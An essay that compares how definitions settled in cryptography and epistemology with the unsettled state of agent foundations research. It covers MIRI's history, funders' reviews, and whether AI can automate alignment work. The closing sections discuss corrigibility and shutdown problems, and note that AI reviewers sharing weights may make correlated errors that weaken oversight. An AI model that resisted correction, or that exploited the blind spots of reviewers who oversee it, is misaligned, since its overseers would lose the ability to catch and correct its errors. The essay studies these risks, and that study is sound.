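Until the early 1980s, cryptographers trusted an encryption scheme mainly because clever people had failed to break it. *On the Role of Definitions in and Beyond Cryptography* (Rogaway, 2004) traces the change to Shafi Goldwasser and Silvio Micali, who in 1982 defined what encryption should achieve and proved that a particular scheme achieved it, assuming a certain mathematical problem is hard.

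In public-key encryption, anyone can encrypt a message with the recipient's public key, but only the recipient can decrypt it. *Why Chosen Ciphertext Security Matters* (Shoup, 1998) compares ideal encryption to a secure envelope. The original form of RSA, a widely used scheme, falls short because it always encrypts the same message in the same way. If an eavesdropper knows that an investor's order must be "buy", "sell" or "hold", she can encrypt all three and see which result matches the encrypted order.

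Goldwasser and Micali's definition, *semantic security*, rules this out. It is equivalent to a game:

1. The attacker chooses two messages.
2. Someone tosses a coin to pick one of them and encrypts it.
3. The attacker guesses which message it was.

The scheme is secure if no efficient attacker does noticeably better than 50%. Encryption therefore has to be randomized, so that an attacker gains nothing by encrypting both messages again and comparing the results.

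An attacker may still be able to alter a message without reading it. Suppose two companies send encrypted bids for a contract, and the lower bid wins. With the original form of RSA, one company can turn its rival's encrypted bid into one that is 10% lower without learning either figure. Semantic security does not rule out this kind of tampering, because some schemes hide a message completely and still allow predictable changes to it.

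Later definitions gave the attacker more power. Shoup's *14 Years of Chosen Ciphertext Security* dates the main changes to 1990 and 1991. The 1990 definition lets the attacker have encrypted messages of its choice decrypted before step 2, and the 1991 definition, known as security against *adaptive chosen-ciphertext attack*, lets it continue afterwards. Under the 1991 definition, an attacker that can predictably alter the encrypted message wins easily by having the altered version decrypted and working back to the original. Shoup explains that, with suitable definitions, resisting these attacks is equivalent to preventing such alterations. In *Relations Among Notions of Security for Public-Key Encryption Schemes*, Bellare, Desai and colleagues (1998) compared definitions based on secrecy with definitions based on preventing alterations, against three strengths of attack. For each pair, they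 proved either that one definition implies the other or that some scheme meets one and fails the other.

The 1991 definition has one exception: the attacker cannot ask for the decryption of the message it is trying to identify. This exception resembles monster-barring, but it has a good reason. Without it, as lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare point out, the definition would be trivial. The attacker could ask for the answer, and no scheme would be secure.

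Many people thought the stronger definition was too strict because it seemed unrealistic that a victim would decrypt whatever an attacker sent. In 1998, Bleichenbacher's *Chosen Ciphertext Attacks Against Protocols Based on the RSA Encryption Standard PKCS* showed that an attacker needs much less help than that. Some web servers using SSL, the protocol that protected connections to websites, returned an error message if a decrypted message had the wrong format. Each reply revealed one bit of information, and an attacker could decrypt an intercepted message by sending between 300,000 and two million carefully chosen ones.

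The attack came seven years after researchers had published a definition that ruled it out. It showed engineers which of the existing definitions they needed, but the definition itself didn't change. The maintainers of the RSA standard began moving to a method published in 1994 that had a partial argument for its security against such attacks. Shoup acknowledges that small changes to SSL would also have stopped Bleichenbacher's attack, but argues that nobody would have made them without already suspecting a weakness.

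Mihir Bellare and Rogaway defined security for protocols that give two computers a temporary shared key. In their definition, an attacker tried to tell the real key from a random one, and had to do this as its last move. Charles Rackoff found a protocol that met the definition but was unsafe for some later uses of the key. Bellare and Rogaway traced the fault to the last-move rule and removed that rule. Rogaway expects most first attempts at a complicated definition to contain poor choices or errors.

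Rogaway credits definitions with making faults easier to find. When the US National Security Agency released a scheme for keeping messages both secret and authentic, he broke it in less than a day. He attributes this to knowing the definition of that goal, which he thinks the agency's designers had not absorbed. He helped develop the definition, so he is not neutral about its value, but another group also broke the scheme right away.

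Koblitz and Menezes (2011) are more sceptical in *Another Look at Security Definitions*. They found surprising uncertainty about the right definitions for digital signatures, encryption with a shared key, and systems that leak some information. They also object that even elegant definitions leave out many types of attack. The history of the RSA standard supports this objection. Manger found that implementations of the replacement method were also likely to be open to a chosen-ciphertext attack, because a program can reveal things that the mathematical description of a scheme omits. A proof of security covers only the attacks its definition describes. But this criticism applies to what people infer from the definitions, and is no reason to return to semantic security alone.

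### Knowledge

A lucky guess can be true without being knowledge. Philosophers therefore considered defining knowledge as *justified true belief*, meaning that a person knows something if it is true, they believe it, and they have good reason to believe it. Edmund Gettier published two counterexamples in 1963. In one, Smith has strong evidence that Jones owns a Ford. He infers that either Jones owns a Ford or Brown is in Barcelona, although he has no idea where Brown is. But Jones's car is rented, and Brown happens to be in Barcelona. Smith's belief is justified, but it is true only by luck, so it doesn't seem to be knowledge.

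The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Analysis of Knowledge* (2001) reports much older examples of the same kind. Around 770, the Indian philosopher Dharmottara described travellers who see a mirage, walk towards it, and find real water under a rock. After Gettier, philosophers proposed many repairs, and others soon found cases against them:

| Proposed condition | Case against it |
|---|---|
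| The belief does not rest on a false premise | James sees a lifelike robot dog and believes there is a dog in the field. There is one, hidden from view. He has inferred nothing from a false premise, but he doesn't seem to know. |
| The person would not hold the belief if it were false | George could know that he has hands but could not know that he isn't a handless victim of a deceiving demon. |
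| The person could not easily have been wrong | A guest follows correct directions to a party and seems to know where it is. He would have been misled if he had worn the costume he nearly chose. |
| A reliable process produced the belief (replacing justification) | Henry looks at the only real barn in a county full of fake barn fronts. His eyesight is reliable, but he is right by luck. |
| The fact itself caused the belief (replacing justification) | The real barn caused Henry's belief, but he is still right by luck. |

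Some of these cases are disputed. A defender of the third condition can deny that the other costume was a near enough possibility to count, and Ernest Sosa accepts that Henry knows he is looking at a barn. But no repair has won wide acceptance.

Linda Zagzebski explained in 1994 why the repairs kept failing. She showed how to construct a counterexample to any definition that adds a condition to justified true belief, as long as a justified belief can meet that condition and still be false. The construction starts with such a false belief. Mary, who has good eyesight, sees a man in the living room who looks exactly like her husband and believes that her husband is there, but the man is her husband's brother. The belief becomes true by luck if her husband is also in the room, out of sight. Mary then has a justified true belief that meets the extra condition, but she doesn't know that her husband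 is there.

One way to escape this recipe is to require that the belief isn't true merely by luck. But some luck is harmless, since a person who wins an encyclopedia in a raffle can still learn from it. The harmful kind is hard to specify without already relying on the idea of knowledge. Timothy Williamson concluded that knowledge is more basic than the concepts philosophers had tried to define it with, and that looking for such a definition was therefore a mistake.

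Weatherson (2003), in *What Good are Counterexamples?*, suggests that philosophers may have given up the original definition too quickly. In ethics, people do not usually abandon a theory as soon as it conflicts with intuition in one case. Intuitions about how to classify things can also be wrong. People once counted whales as fish because they live in the sea, but other similarities among fish turned out to matter more. Weatherson would judge a definition by four tests:

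1. It should conflict with few intuitions, especially strong ones.
2. It should not have unacceptable theoretical consequences.
3. It should pick out something theoretically important, using other important ideas.
4. It should be simple.

Justified true belief does badly on the first test, but Weatherson thinks it may do better than its rivals on the others. He argues that accepting it would not give the word "knowledge" a new meaning, because a word refers to the most natural category close to the way people use it. If philosophers have spent decades repairing the definition without finding a natural category that fits everyone's intuitions, the nearest one may be justified true belief, and the people in Gettier's cases may have knowledge after all. Demski responded similarly to the case of the bomb in the box, keeping the theory and rejecting the intuition about the case.

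Weatherson also reports a good reply from Peter Klein. In ordinary cases, a belief is justified partly because it is true, while in Gettier's cases the belief's justification and truth are unrelated. Justified true belief may therefore cover two different things, just as "animals that live in the sea" covers whales and sharks. If so, it fails the third test as well as the first. Weatherson finds this argument plausible and thinks it is the right way to use a counterexample, because it explains what is wrong with the category. A later paper, *Is Knowledge Justified True Belief?*, examines his defence and concludes that knowledge is not justified true belief.

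### A controlled test with language models

These histories lasted for years and involved many people, so it is hard to tell how much the counterexamples contributed. *The Counterexample Game* (Drucker and Mahowald, 2026) isolated the process of revising definitions after counterexamples by having language models carry it out. Drucker and Mahowald chose 20 concepts, ten nouns and ten verbs, and Drucker, a philosopher, wrote a simple definition of each. He defined a friend as "A person you like who also likes you." One model gave a counterexample, another revised the definition, and the process repeated. The instructions for revising prohibited changing the subject, making the definition trivial, or just listing exceptions.

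In the main experiment, each step went at random to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-5 or Gemini 2.0 Flash. Each concept had six runs of 50 rounds, making 6,000 rounds in all. In half the runs, the models saw all earlier counterexamples and revisions, and in the other half they saw only the current definition. Claude Opus 4.5 played both roles in a shorter version with ten rounds per run, and judged the results of both versions.

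| Main experiment | Start | After 50 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Average length of definition | 11 words | 95 words |
| Conciseness, out of 5 | 4.9 | 1.7 |
| Valid counterexamples | 48% | 9% |

Accuracy rose slightly in the first two rounds and then levelled off. Seeing the earlier rounds made little difference. Claude Opus 4.5 produced more valid counterexamples overall than the mixed group (36% against 21%). Its success rate also fell quickly, though, from 69% in the first round to between 17% and 30% in the last five.

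Valid counterexamples became less common, as they would if the definitions were improving, but accuracy did not improve, and the models kept revising definitions in response to invalid objections. One objection to defining "neighbour" as someone in close proximity was that a rural family's nearest neighbours lived two miles away. All the judges rejected it because two miles can be close in the countryside. The models also went back and forth on some definitions. They added or removed the requirement that an expert understand principles, and not just know facts, about four times in each run.

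To check the model judge, Drucker, Mahowald and three philosophy graduate students rated 60 counterexamples from the early rounds of the shorter version. On average they accepted 32%, while Claude Opus 4.5 accepted 60%, so Drucker and Mahowald treat the model's figures for valid counterexamples as upper limits. All five raters accepted the case of a stressed professional poker player as an objection to defining a game as "an activity done for fun". Overall, though, any two of them agreed on only 57% to 78% of the examples. The finding that accuracy stopped improving is less secure, because it depends only on the model's ratings.

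The experiment also did not compare the models with people playing the same game, so it does not show that human philosophers would have done better in 50 quick rounds. The four models it used are much weaker than the best ones available now. The experiment is better evidence about the routine than about the limits of AI. In each round, the models had a definition and one new case, but no theorem or practical task that the definition had to serve.

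### Why some definitions settled

Agreeing on counterexamples is not enough to settle a definition. Nearly all epistemologists accept that Gettier's cases refute the definition of knowledge as justified true belief, but they still haven't agreed on a replacement.

In computability and encryption, people needed the definitions to prove something else. Church and Turing used theirs to prove that Hilbert's decision problem has no solution. People who design secure protocols need to know which property of encryption to rely on, and Shoup argues that resistance to chosen-ciphertext attack is both necessary and sufficient when a protocol treats encryption as a secure envelope. Such a result gives people a reason to add conditions to a definition and a reason to stop. Edward Craig tried to find a similar role for knowledge by suggesting that people use the concept to identify reliable informants.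 He was willing to tolerate some counterexamples to the resulting account, but no theorem depends on it, so others have less reason to tolerate them.

Being able to compare definitions by proof also helped researchers. Church's and Turing's definitions of computability turned out to be equivalent, and Bellare and colleagues worked out which definitions of secure encryption were stronger than others. Philosophers can prove that two conditions on knowledge differ, but to choose between them they usually have to rely on intuitions about hypothetical cases, such as those involving fake barns or robot dogs.

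The fields also differed in how readily new counterexamples could be produced. The argument that defeated primitive recursion does not work against Turing machines, but Zagzebski's recipe produces a counterexample to any added condition that leaves room for a false belief. Encryption is in between, because new uses and new kinds of attack still lead to new definitions. But Rogaway points out that a good definition has a central idea that survives such changes. In encryption, that idea is still an attacker who tries to tell two cases apart.

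## How progress can be judged without an agreed standard

Cryptographers can often prove that one definition of security is stronger than another, and a successful attack can show them what a definition leaves out. Agent foundations has had less evidence of this kind. People who know the work well disagree about how much progress it has made, including some who have had to decide whether to fund it or keep doing it. Thomas Kuhn and Imre Lakatos each proposed a way to judge a field when no single test is decisive.

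### Kuhn on fields without a paradigm

In *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962), Kuhn called an achievement a paradigm if a scientific community accepts it as a model for further work. It must be impressive enough to draw people away from rival approaches, and must also leave them enough problems to solve. Before a field has a paradigm, competing schools disagree about what the subject is and which facts matter, so each writer has to start from the foundations.

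One of Kuhn's examples is the study of electricity in the early eighteenth century. Some researchers treated attraction and friction as the basic effects, some gave repulsion equal importance, and others thought of electricity as a fluid that ran through conductors. Benjamin Franklin's theory then explained the Leyden jar, a device for storing electric charge, and gave most researchers a common starting point. They could stop arguing about foundations and work on detailed puzzles, and they could usually tell when someone had solved one.

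Kuhn's account doesn't depend on experiments, because a proof can play the same role as Franklin's theory. A commenter on *Does your paradigm beget new, good, paradigms?* suggests that paradigms concern how groups decide which work is good, and that groups agree most easily when somebody solves a problem they already recognised. Occasionally an idea creates a paradigm by clearing up everyone's confusion, as the commenter thinks the Church–Turing thesis did for computation. Agent foundations still looks more like Kuhn's competing schools. In 2026 the LessWrong page *Agent foundations* listed work on natural latents, on AIXI (Hutter's model of an ideal agent with unlimited computing power) and on infra-Bayesianism (a theory of learning for agents whose hypotheses only partly describe the world). These approaches start from different mathematics.

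Kuhn did not promise that a "pre-paradigmatic" field would succeed, although the label can suggest it, and he left open whether parts of social science had any paradigms yet. The post proposes asking whether a line of research is likely to lead to better paradigms, as well as whether it is getting results now. It recalls a researcher who didn't think natural abstraction, the idea behind natural latents, was a good paradigm but expected it to lead to a better one. The researcher guessed that the right paradigm was about three paradigms away, and with that many steps left, almost any result could count as progress.

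### Lakatos on predicting and patching

In 1970 Lakatos proposed judging research programmes, by which he meant whole series of theories over time. Researchers in a programme protect a hard core of ideas and change the surrounding assumptions when something goes wrong. Every programme faces counterexamples, so having some does not discredit it. A programme is progressive if the changes lead to surprising predictions, some of which come true, and degenerating if the changes only accommodate what people already know. Newton's mechanics was progressive by this test. Edmond Halley used it to predict that a comet would return around the end of 1758, and it did.

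Without experiments, a formal definition can still be judged by whether it has consequences that nobody built in, which are the closest equivalent to surprising predictions. Logical induction does well by this standard because its designers aimed at two desiderata and then derived ten more. Harms's patch to the corrigibility formula does badly because drawing a third value system removed one counterexample but explained nothing new.

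This version of the test is weaker than the original. Whether a consequence is surprising depends on what the researchers were aiming at, which outsiders can't easily check. Halley's comet could have failed to appear, and the conjecture about stochastic and deterministic natural latents could have failed too. But the conjecture's success only shows how two definitions are related. It doesn't show whether either describes real agents.

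Lakatos also set no deadline for abandoning a degenerating programme. He accepted that such a programme can recover, and that people may reasonably stay with it if they are honest about its record. His friend Paul Feyerabend objected that a standard without a time limit never requires anyone to stop. That is a serious gap for a funder, who has to decide by a certain date.

### Six tests

The history of agent foundations suggests six more specific tests:

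| Test | What it can detect | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| One criterion entails many desiderata | A common idea behind requirements that seemed separate | The same people may choose the criterion, the list and the formal versions |
| Independent routes lead to one definition | A concept that doesn't depend on one notation or school | Researchers who read each other's work may share a mistake |
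| Impossibility results | Requirements that nobody can meet together | The proof may rest on an assumption that people can drop |
| Outsiders use the work | Value to people with no stake in it | Outsiders may overlook unfamiliar work or adopt fashionable work |
| Predictions about real systems | A connection between the mathematics and actual agents | Loose predictions are easy to confirm |
| Less confusion among researchers | Questions that people can now state precisely | People can feel less confused and still be wrong |

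MIRI calls the last of these "deconfusion". Yudkowsky explained the idea in an email that appears in Soares (2016), *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project's Anonymized Reviews*. He wrote that Armstrong's original proposal for utility indifference "completely failed to work" but was still a lot of conceptual progress. He said it took people from joking that it might be dangerous to hold an AI's off switch to seeing an open problem and knowing one solution that didn't work.

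Yudkowsky expected useful ideas to have simple cores that would look easy to find to a reviewer who hadn't struggled with the problem for years. He regarded results that looked difficult as a sign that MIRI was still flailing around. Some discoveries may happen this way, but on this view a reviewer can say little against the work, because the reviewer may be underrating a result that looks easy, and MIRI can agree that a difficult-looking one isn't the final answer.

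Impossibility results are part of the field's plan. A summary in *AI for Agent Foundations etc.?* describes the aim as understanding agents rigorously, finding out what is impossible and what is necessary, and using this knowledge to design safe systems. *Toward a Kantian refutation of Agent Foundations*, an unfinished post, would examine whether the field's own goal is impossible. It says that none of the field's progress makes the goal feel closer, and that people fail and give up without anyone having shown that the goal is out of reach.

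The post takes its model from Immanuel Kant, who listed the possible concepts of God and argued that none had enough content to support a proof of God's existence. A similar refutation of agent foundations would list every level of abstraction at which an agent could be defined and show that none supports the theorems people want. Computation passes this test, because even its most abstract definitions have enough content to support a proof that Turing's and Church's are equivalent. Nobody has shown whether agents pass or fail it.

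### Twelve reviewers in 2016

Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, sought outside opinions in 2016 when it was deciding whether to fund MIRI. It asked twelve anonymous reviewers, four of its own technical advisers and eight outside experts, to assess recent papers. Soares replied to the reviews of three papers. One was about getting a theorem prover to reason about its own logic. The other two were about logical uncertainty, one on respecting logical relations and the other on learning from frequencies.

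Most of the comments he quotes were lukewarm. One outside reviewer liked the general area but was "unexcited by the particular problems". Another wasn't very impressed by the paper on logical relations, and called its significance "to a large extent a subjective question". A third thought the setting of the paper on frequencies was too general to analyse or use.

An internal reviewer objected to guarantees that hold only in the limit. A system could meet them and still assign certainty to a statement it hadn't proved, as long as more computation would eventually correct the error. The reviewer preferred work like double Q-learning, which corrected a popular learning algorithm's tendency to overestimate how good its situation was and made working systems perform better.

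Soares agreed with much of this. He found neither paper on logical uncertainty very compelling on its own. MIRI was interested in how to combine the two methods, which its researchers had by then worked out in the forthcoming *Logical Induction*. The reviewers judged the two papers before the combined result was published, so their verdicts tell us little about the eventual theory.

Soares also denied that MIRI wanted to build AI out of theorem provers. He said logic was just the simplest setting for studying a reasoner that can't work out every consequence of what it knows. One internal reviewer expected real systems to rely on rules of thumb instead. Soares replied that if those rules approximate an ideal method that doesn't work, they probably won't work well either.

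The technical objections were easier to settle. One reviewer asked why the paper on frequencies hadn't used a standard method that gives more weight to forecasters with better records. The paper already had a counterexample, in which each toss of a fair coin fixes a long run of outcomes. If the coin lands heads, a forecaster who always predicts heads builds an excellent record during the run. By the end of the run, the method gives heads a probability close to 1, although the next toss is still 50–50. Giving older results less weight doesn't solve the problem.

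The same reviewer found gaps in the paper's main proof. Soares conceded that it was "a bit lax", and Jessica Taylor, then at MIRI, wrote a note proving the disputed steps. Reviewers and researchers could agree on whether a proof was complete, but they had no similar way to settle whether the theorem mattered.

Soares wrote down his expectations before the reviews. For the paper on frequencies, he predicted an 8% chance that an outside reviewer would give a good verdict, a 57% chance of a middling one and a 35% chance of a bad one. He correctly predicted complaints that the paper ignored standard simplifications. He also wrote that he would be quite surprised if anyone found errors beyond typos, so the gaps in the proof count against his forecast. Although the forecasts show that he understood how outsiders would react, they don't show that the outsiders were wrong, because people can often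 predict fair criticism.

### One funder's estimate

Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $500,000 in 2016 despite strong reservations. Daniel Dewey, who led its work on technical AI safety research, set out his reasons for doubt in 2017. He agreed with MIRI that existing theories of ideal reasoning were unsatisfying, and that basic science often uncovers important truths nobody could have predicted. His estimates fell in three steps:

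1. He gave about a 25% chance that the work would apply to early advanced AI systems. He had found no case in which a complete axiomatic theory of reasoning had helped anyone design or repair an AI system.
2. Few AI researchers supported the work, including ones he considered thoughtful about the risks. This lowered to about 20% his estimate that a mature version would help significantly if people did little other alignment research.
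3. Other approaches looked more promising, especially training AI systems to reason from human examples and feedback. Allowing for these, he put the chance at about 10%.

He still favoured some funding. Hardly anyone else was likely to pay for the work, and he respected the judgement of the people doing it.

Dewey treated the indifference of philosophers and AI researchers differently, and he gave a reason. He thought MIRI's work on decision theory was a very significant step forward for philosophy, even though few philosophers had taken it up. He attributed their indifference to social barriers and poor communication, largely because a handful of philosophers who had studied the work closely thought well of it. He didn't explain AI researchers' indifference the same way, because their reviews had described the papers accurately and he had no comparable group of experts who disagreed with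 them. His reasoning is consistent, but both conclusions rest on the judgment of a few people he trusted.

Soares replied that basic theory helps people choose the right tools and see whether they are making progress, as probability theory does in machine learning. He compared an early mistake in AI design to the decision in the early 1970s by the designers of the programming language C to mark the end of a piece of text with a special character instead of recording its length. That choice was still causing security flaws decades later. Dewey asked which kinds of failure MIRI's research would prevent. Soares answered that a research problem seldom corresponds to one failure, and that better understanding should help with many. That may be true, but his answer gives a funder no early way to tell whether the research is working.

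Later in 2017, Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $3.75 million over three years, partly because a machine learning researcher whom its advisers rated highly had reviewed logical induction very positively. The advisers were still sceptical on balance, but Open Philanthropy now saw a stronger case that the research might be extremely valuable. But a favourable review is weaker evidence than use, and no working AI system depended on logical induction.

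The systems that companies later built fit Dewey's first and third points. They learn from enormous amounts of human text and feedback, and nobody designed them from a theory of ideal reasoning. This supports his doubts about whether MIRI's theories would be applied, but it does not show that learning from people is enough to make a much more capable system safe, which was the other part of his disagreement with MIRI.

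### MIRI's change of strategy

In January 2024 MIRI announced that it would put policy and public communication ahead of research. It considered alignment research, including its own, very unlikely to succeed in time to prevent human extinction, and wanted governments to agree to halt progress towards AI more capable than people. Demski announced his departure that August, according to the list of posts on *Agent foundations*, and MIRI's agent foundations team ended. MIRI's decision doesn't show which of its definitions were wrong, because it was based on whether the research would succeed in time, and even a correct definition can arrive too late.

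Taylor, who helped write *Logical Induction* before leaving MIRI, later called the agenda "unambiguously a failed project". She judged it against its goal of completing a general method for turning real decisions into formal problems. She wrote that the team had made some progress but hadn't come close. She considered several explanations. One was that MIRI's basic outlook was right but its strategy of hiring mathematicians and computer scientists to finish the job was wrong. Others were that its starting philosophy was mistaken, or that any attempt at such an all-embracing system would fail.

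One commenter thought ten years was far too short a time to condemn the larger project of explaining thought mathematically, which is much older than MIRI. Another pointed out that MIRI had a team of only about ten people. These replies don't refute Taylor's main claim, because she was judging MIRI by its own goal, but they do make it harder to conclude from MIRI's failure that nobody could succeed.

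Vanessa Kosoy, who works on a mathematical theory of learning agents and once received funding from MIRI, thinks many people concluded that the whole approach was hopeless when MIRI gave up. Kosoy still considers mathematical tools for understanding agents essential to any serious attempt at alignment. In her account, MIRI made solid contributions but became something of an echo chamber and neglected learning theory, complexity theory and control theory. One of the 2016 reviewers had similarly complained that the paper on frequencies reinvented an existing framework with unclear notation. Kosoy wants theorists to work alongside people who run experiments to test their hypotheses. She also argues that MIRI's extreme pessimism is overconfident, because a poor understanding of AI is a reason for uncertainty as well as pessimism.

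Work continued elsewhere on a small scale. Udell, Gietelink Oldenziel and colleagues (2025), in *Announcing*, invited applications for a five-day conference at Carnegie Mellon University in March 2026, with room for about 35 people. Researchers in a field this small may agree only because they know each other.

### How long theory can wait for a test

In *Agent foundations*, Altair defends the field by comparing it with computer science. People worked out a great deal about computation before they had electronic computers, and about quantum computing before they had quantum computers. Altair thinks researchers already have enough experience of agents and now need to understand it, and that more data of the same kind wouldn't help.

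Altair's critics reply that the example of Turing is misleading, because most elegant mathematics never finds a practical use and people remember the exceptions. Computation may also be unusually easy to formalise. One commenter also corrected Altair's claim that Turing was trying to understand computation so that people could build better computers. Turing devised his machines to solve Hilbert's decision problem. He therefore had a precise question from outside his own theory and could tell when he had answered it, whereas agent foundations has few such questions.

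A defender of Altair listed other ideas that began with thought alone, including Einstein's thought experiments about relativity and Claude Shannon's information theory, and added that most experiments are forgotten too. The critic answered that scientists later tested such ideas against observations and discarded those that failed. Altair doesn't reject this. He says he constantly worries about whether his assumptions match reality, and would look for ways to apply a theory once he had one that made strong claims. After more than three years he had no such theory, and he wouldn't be surprised if it took a few more years. The two sides mainly disagree about how long a theory can go without a test, which is the question Lakatos left open.

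Another critic compared the field to string theory, whose subject matter also puts it beyond direct experiment, and asked for a prediction about current or near-future systems. A commenter offered one about Solomonoff's ideal method of prediction, which weighs every possible program that could have produced the data. The commenter had predicted that language models would do reasonably well at this kind of prediction without extra training, and reported that an experiment bore this out. The commenter also cited work by Peter Bloem in which models predicted text better after first training on a similar task.

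These results are encouraging for Solomonoff's theory of ideal prediction, although the commenter calls the connection "very loose". That theory is much older than MIRI's work, and the results don't test the definitions of corrigibility, the updateless decision theories or natural latents.

### What AI changes

In May 2026 an OpenAI model disproved the unit distance conjecture, which Paul Erdős had proposed in 1946. The conjecture concerns how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. Mathematicians had generally believed it, according to Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI*. In the same month, a Google DeepMind team reported that its AI agent had solved 9 of 353 open Erdős problems for a few hundred dollars each. The team had chosen problems that somebody had already written in formal logic.

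The mathematician Thomas Bloom had collected the problems on a website. Erdős sometimes stated them ambiguously, so Bloom had to work out the most sensible version of each. Choosing the right statement is preparatory in number theory, but it is much of the work in agent foundations, where researchers are trying to state correctly what it means to trust a successor or accept correction.

AI therefore makes some of the six tests much easier to apply than others. Once people have written the definitions down, it is a formal question whether a criterion entails a desideratum, whether two definitions are equivalent, or whether a set of requirements is impossible to meet. A model can search for a proof or a counterexample, and a computer can check it. Such a search could find a flaw like the one in Harms's corrigibility formula, because everyone agrees that an AI shouldn't ruin the world. It wouldn't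 settle the dispute over the bomb in MacAskill's box, because everyone can already calculate that functional decision theory recommends burning to death, and they disagree about whether this refutes it.

The clearest AI result on an agent foundations problem in 2026, Lorell's AI-assisted proof about natural latents, fits this pattern because it settled a conjecture that people had already stated precisely. LessWrong.ru's repost feed, *Сборщик RSS-лент* (2026), carries an October article on game theory between a person's present and future selves. The article's author developed the mathematics "with substantial AI assistance".

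Five months before Lorell's proof, a researcher answering the question in *AI for Agent Foundations etc.?* was less impressed with models, finding them most useful as a better search engine. The researcher said they could sometimes complete a dense but conceptually simple proof by combining known facts, but were almost always useless for anything novel, producing words that sounded relevant but made no sense. Models have improved a great deal since March 2026, so this may no longer be accurate. Even if models produce new definitions, people will still have to judge them.

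In *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, Carlsmith explains why it is hard to judge progress without an agreed standard. He divides research by how people evaluate it. Some research aims to raise a number, such as a benchmark score. Normal science, in which he includes mathematics, relies on experiments or formal checks. People can evaluate conceptual research, such as philosophy, only by thinking and arguing about it. Carlsmith puts the 2016 work on logical uncertainty in this last category. That seems right for the question of whether the work's criterion captures good reasoning, but the theorems belong with mathematics.

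Carlsmith suggests ways to test whether AI can help people evaluate conceptual work. Experimenters could plant subtle mistakes in philosophical arguments, find people who miss them, and see whether those people do better with AI assistance. The agent foundations literature could supply material, since it contains many definitions with known flaws, although the published examples may be in the models' training data. These experiments can measure success only where the experimenters already know the answer. Carlsmith hopes that what they learn will carry over to cases where nobody knows the answer.

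Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think*, are less optimistic. They distinguish crisp tasks, such as proving a theorem, from fuzzy ones, such as deciding what a paper implies. Experts can be wrong about fuzzy questions for a long time. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed that light travelled through an invisible medium, the aether, until experiments and Einstein's theory forced them to abandon it. In alignment, researchers might discover such an error by releasing a dangerous system.

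Training can make such errors harder to notice. If developers reward a model for research that people approve of, the mistakes that remain will tend to be the ones reviewers miss. AI reviewers may not solve the problem. Bowkis and colleagues point out that models with the same weights and training data are likely to make related mistakes. A hundred copies of one model might all approve a definition of corrigibility and provide little more evidence than one copy would.
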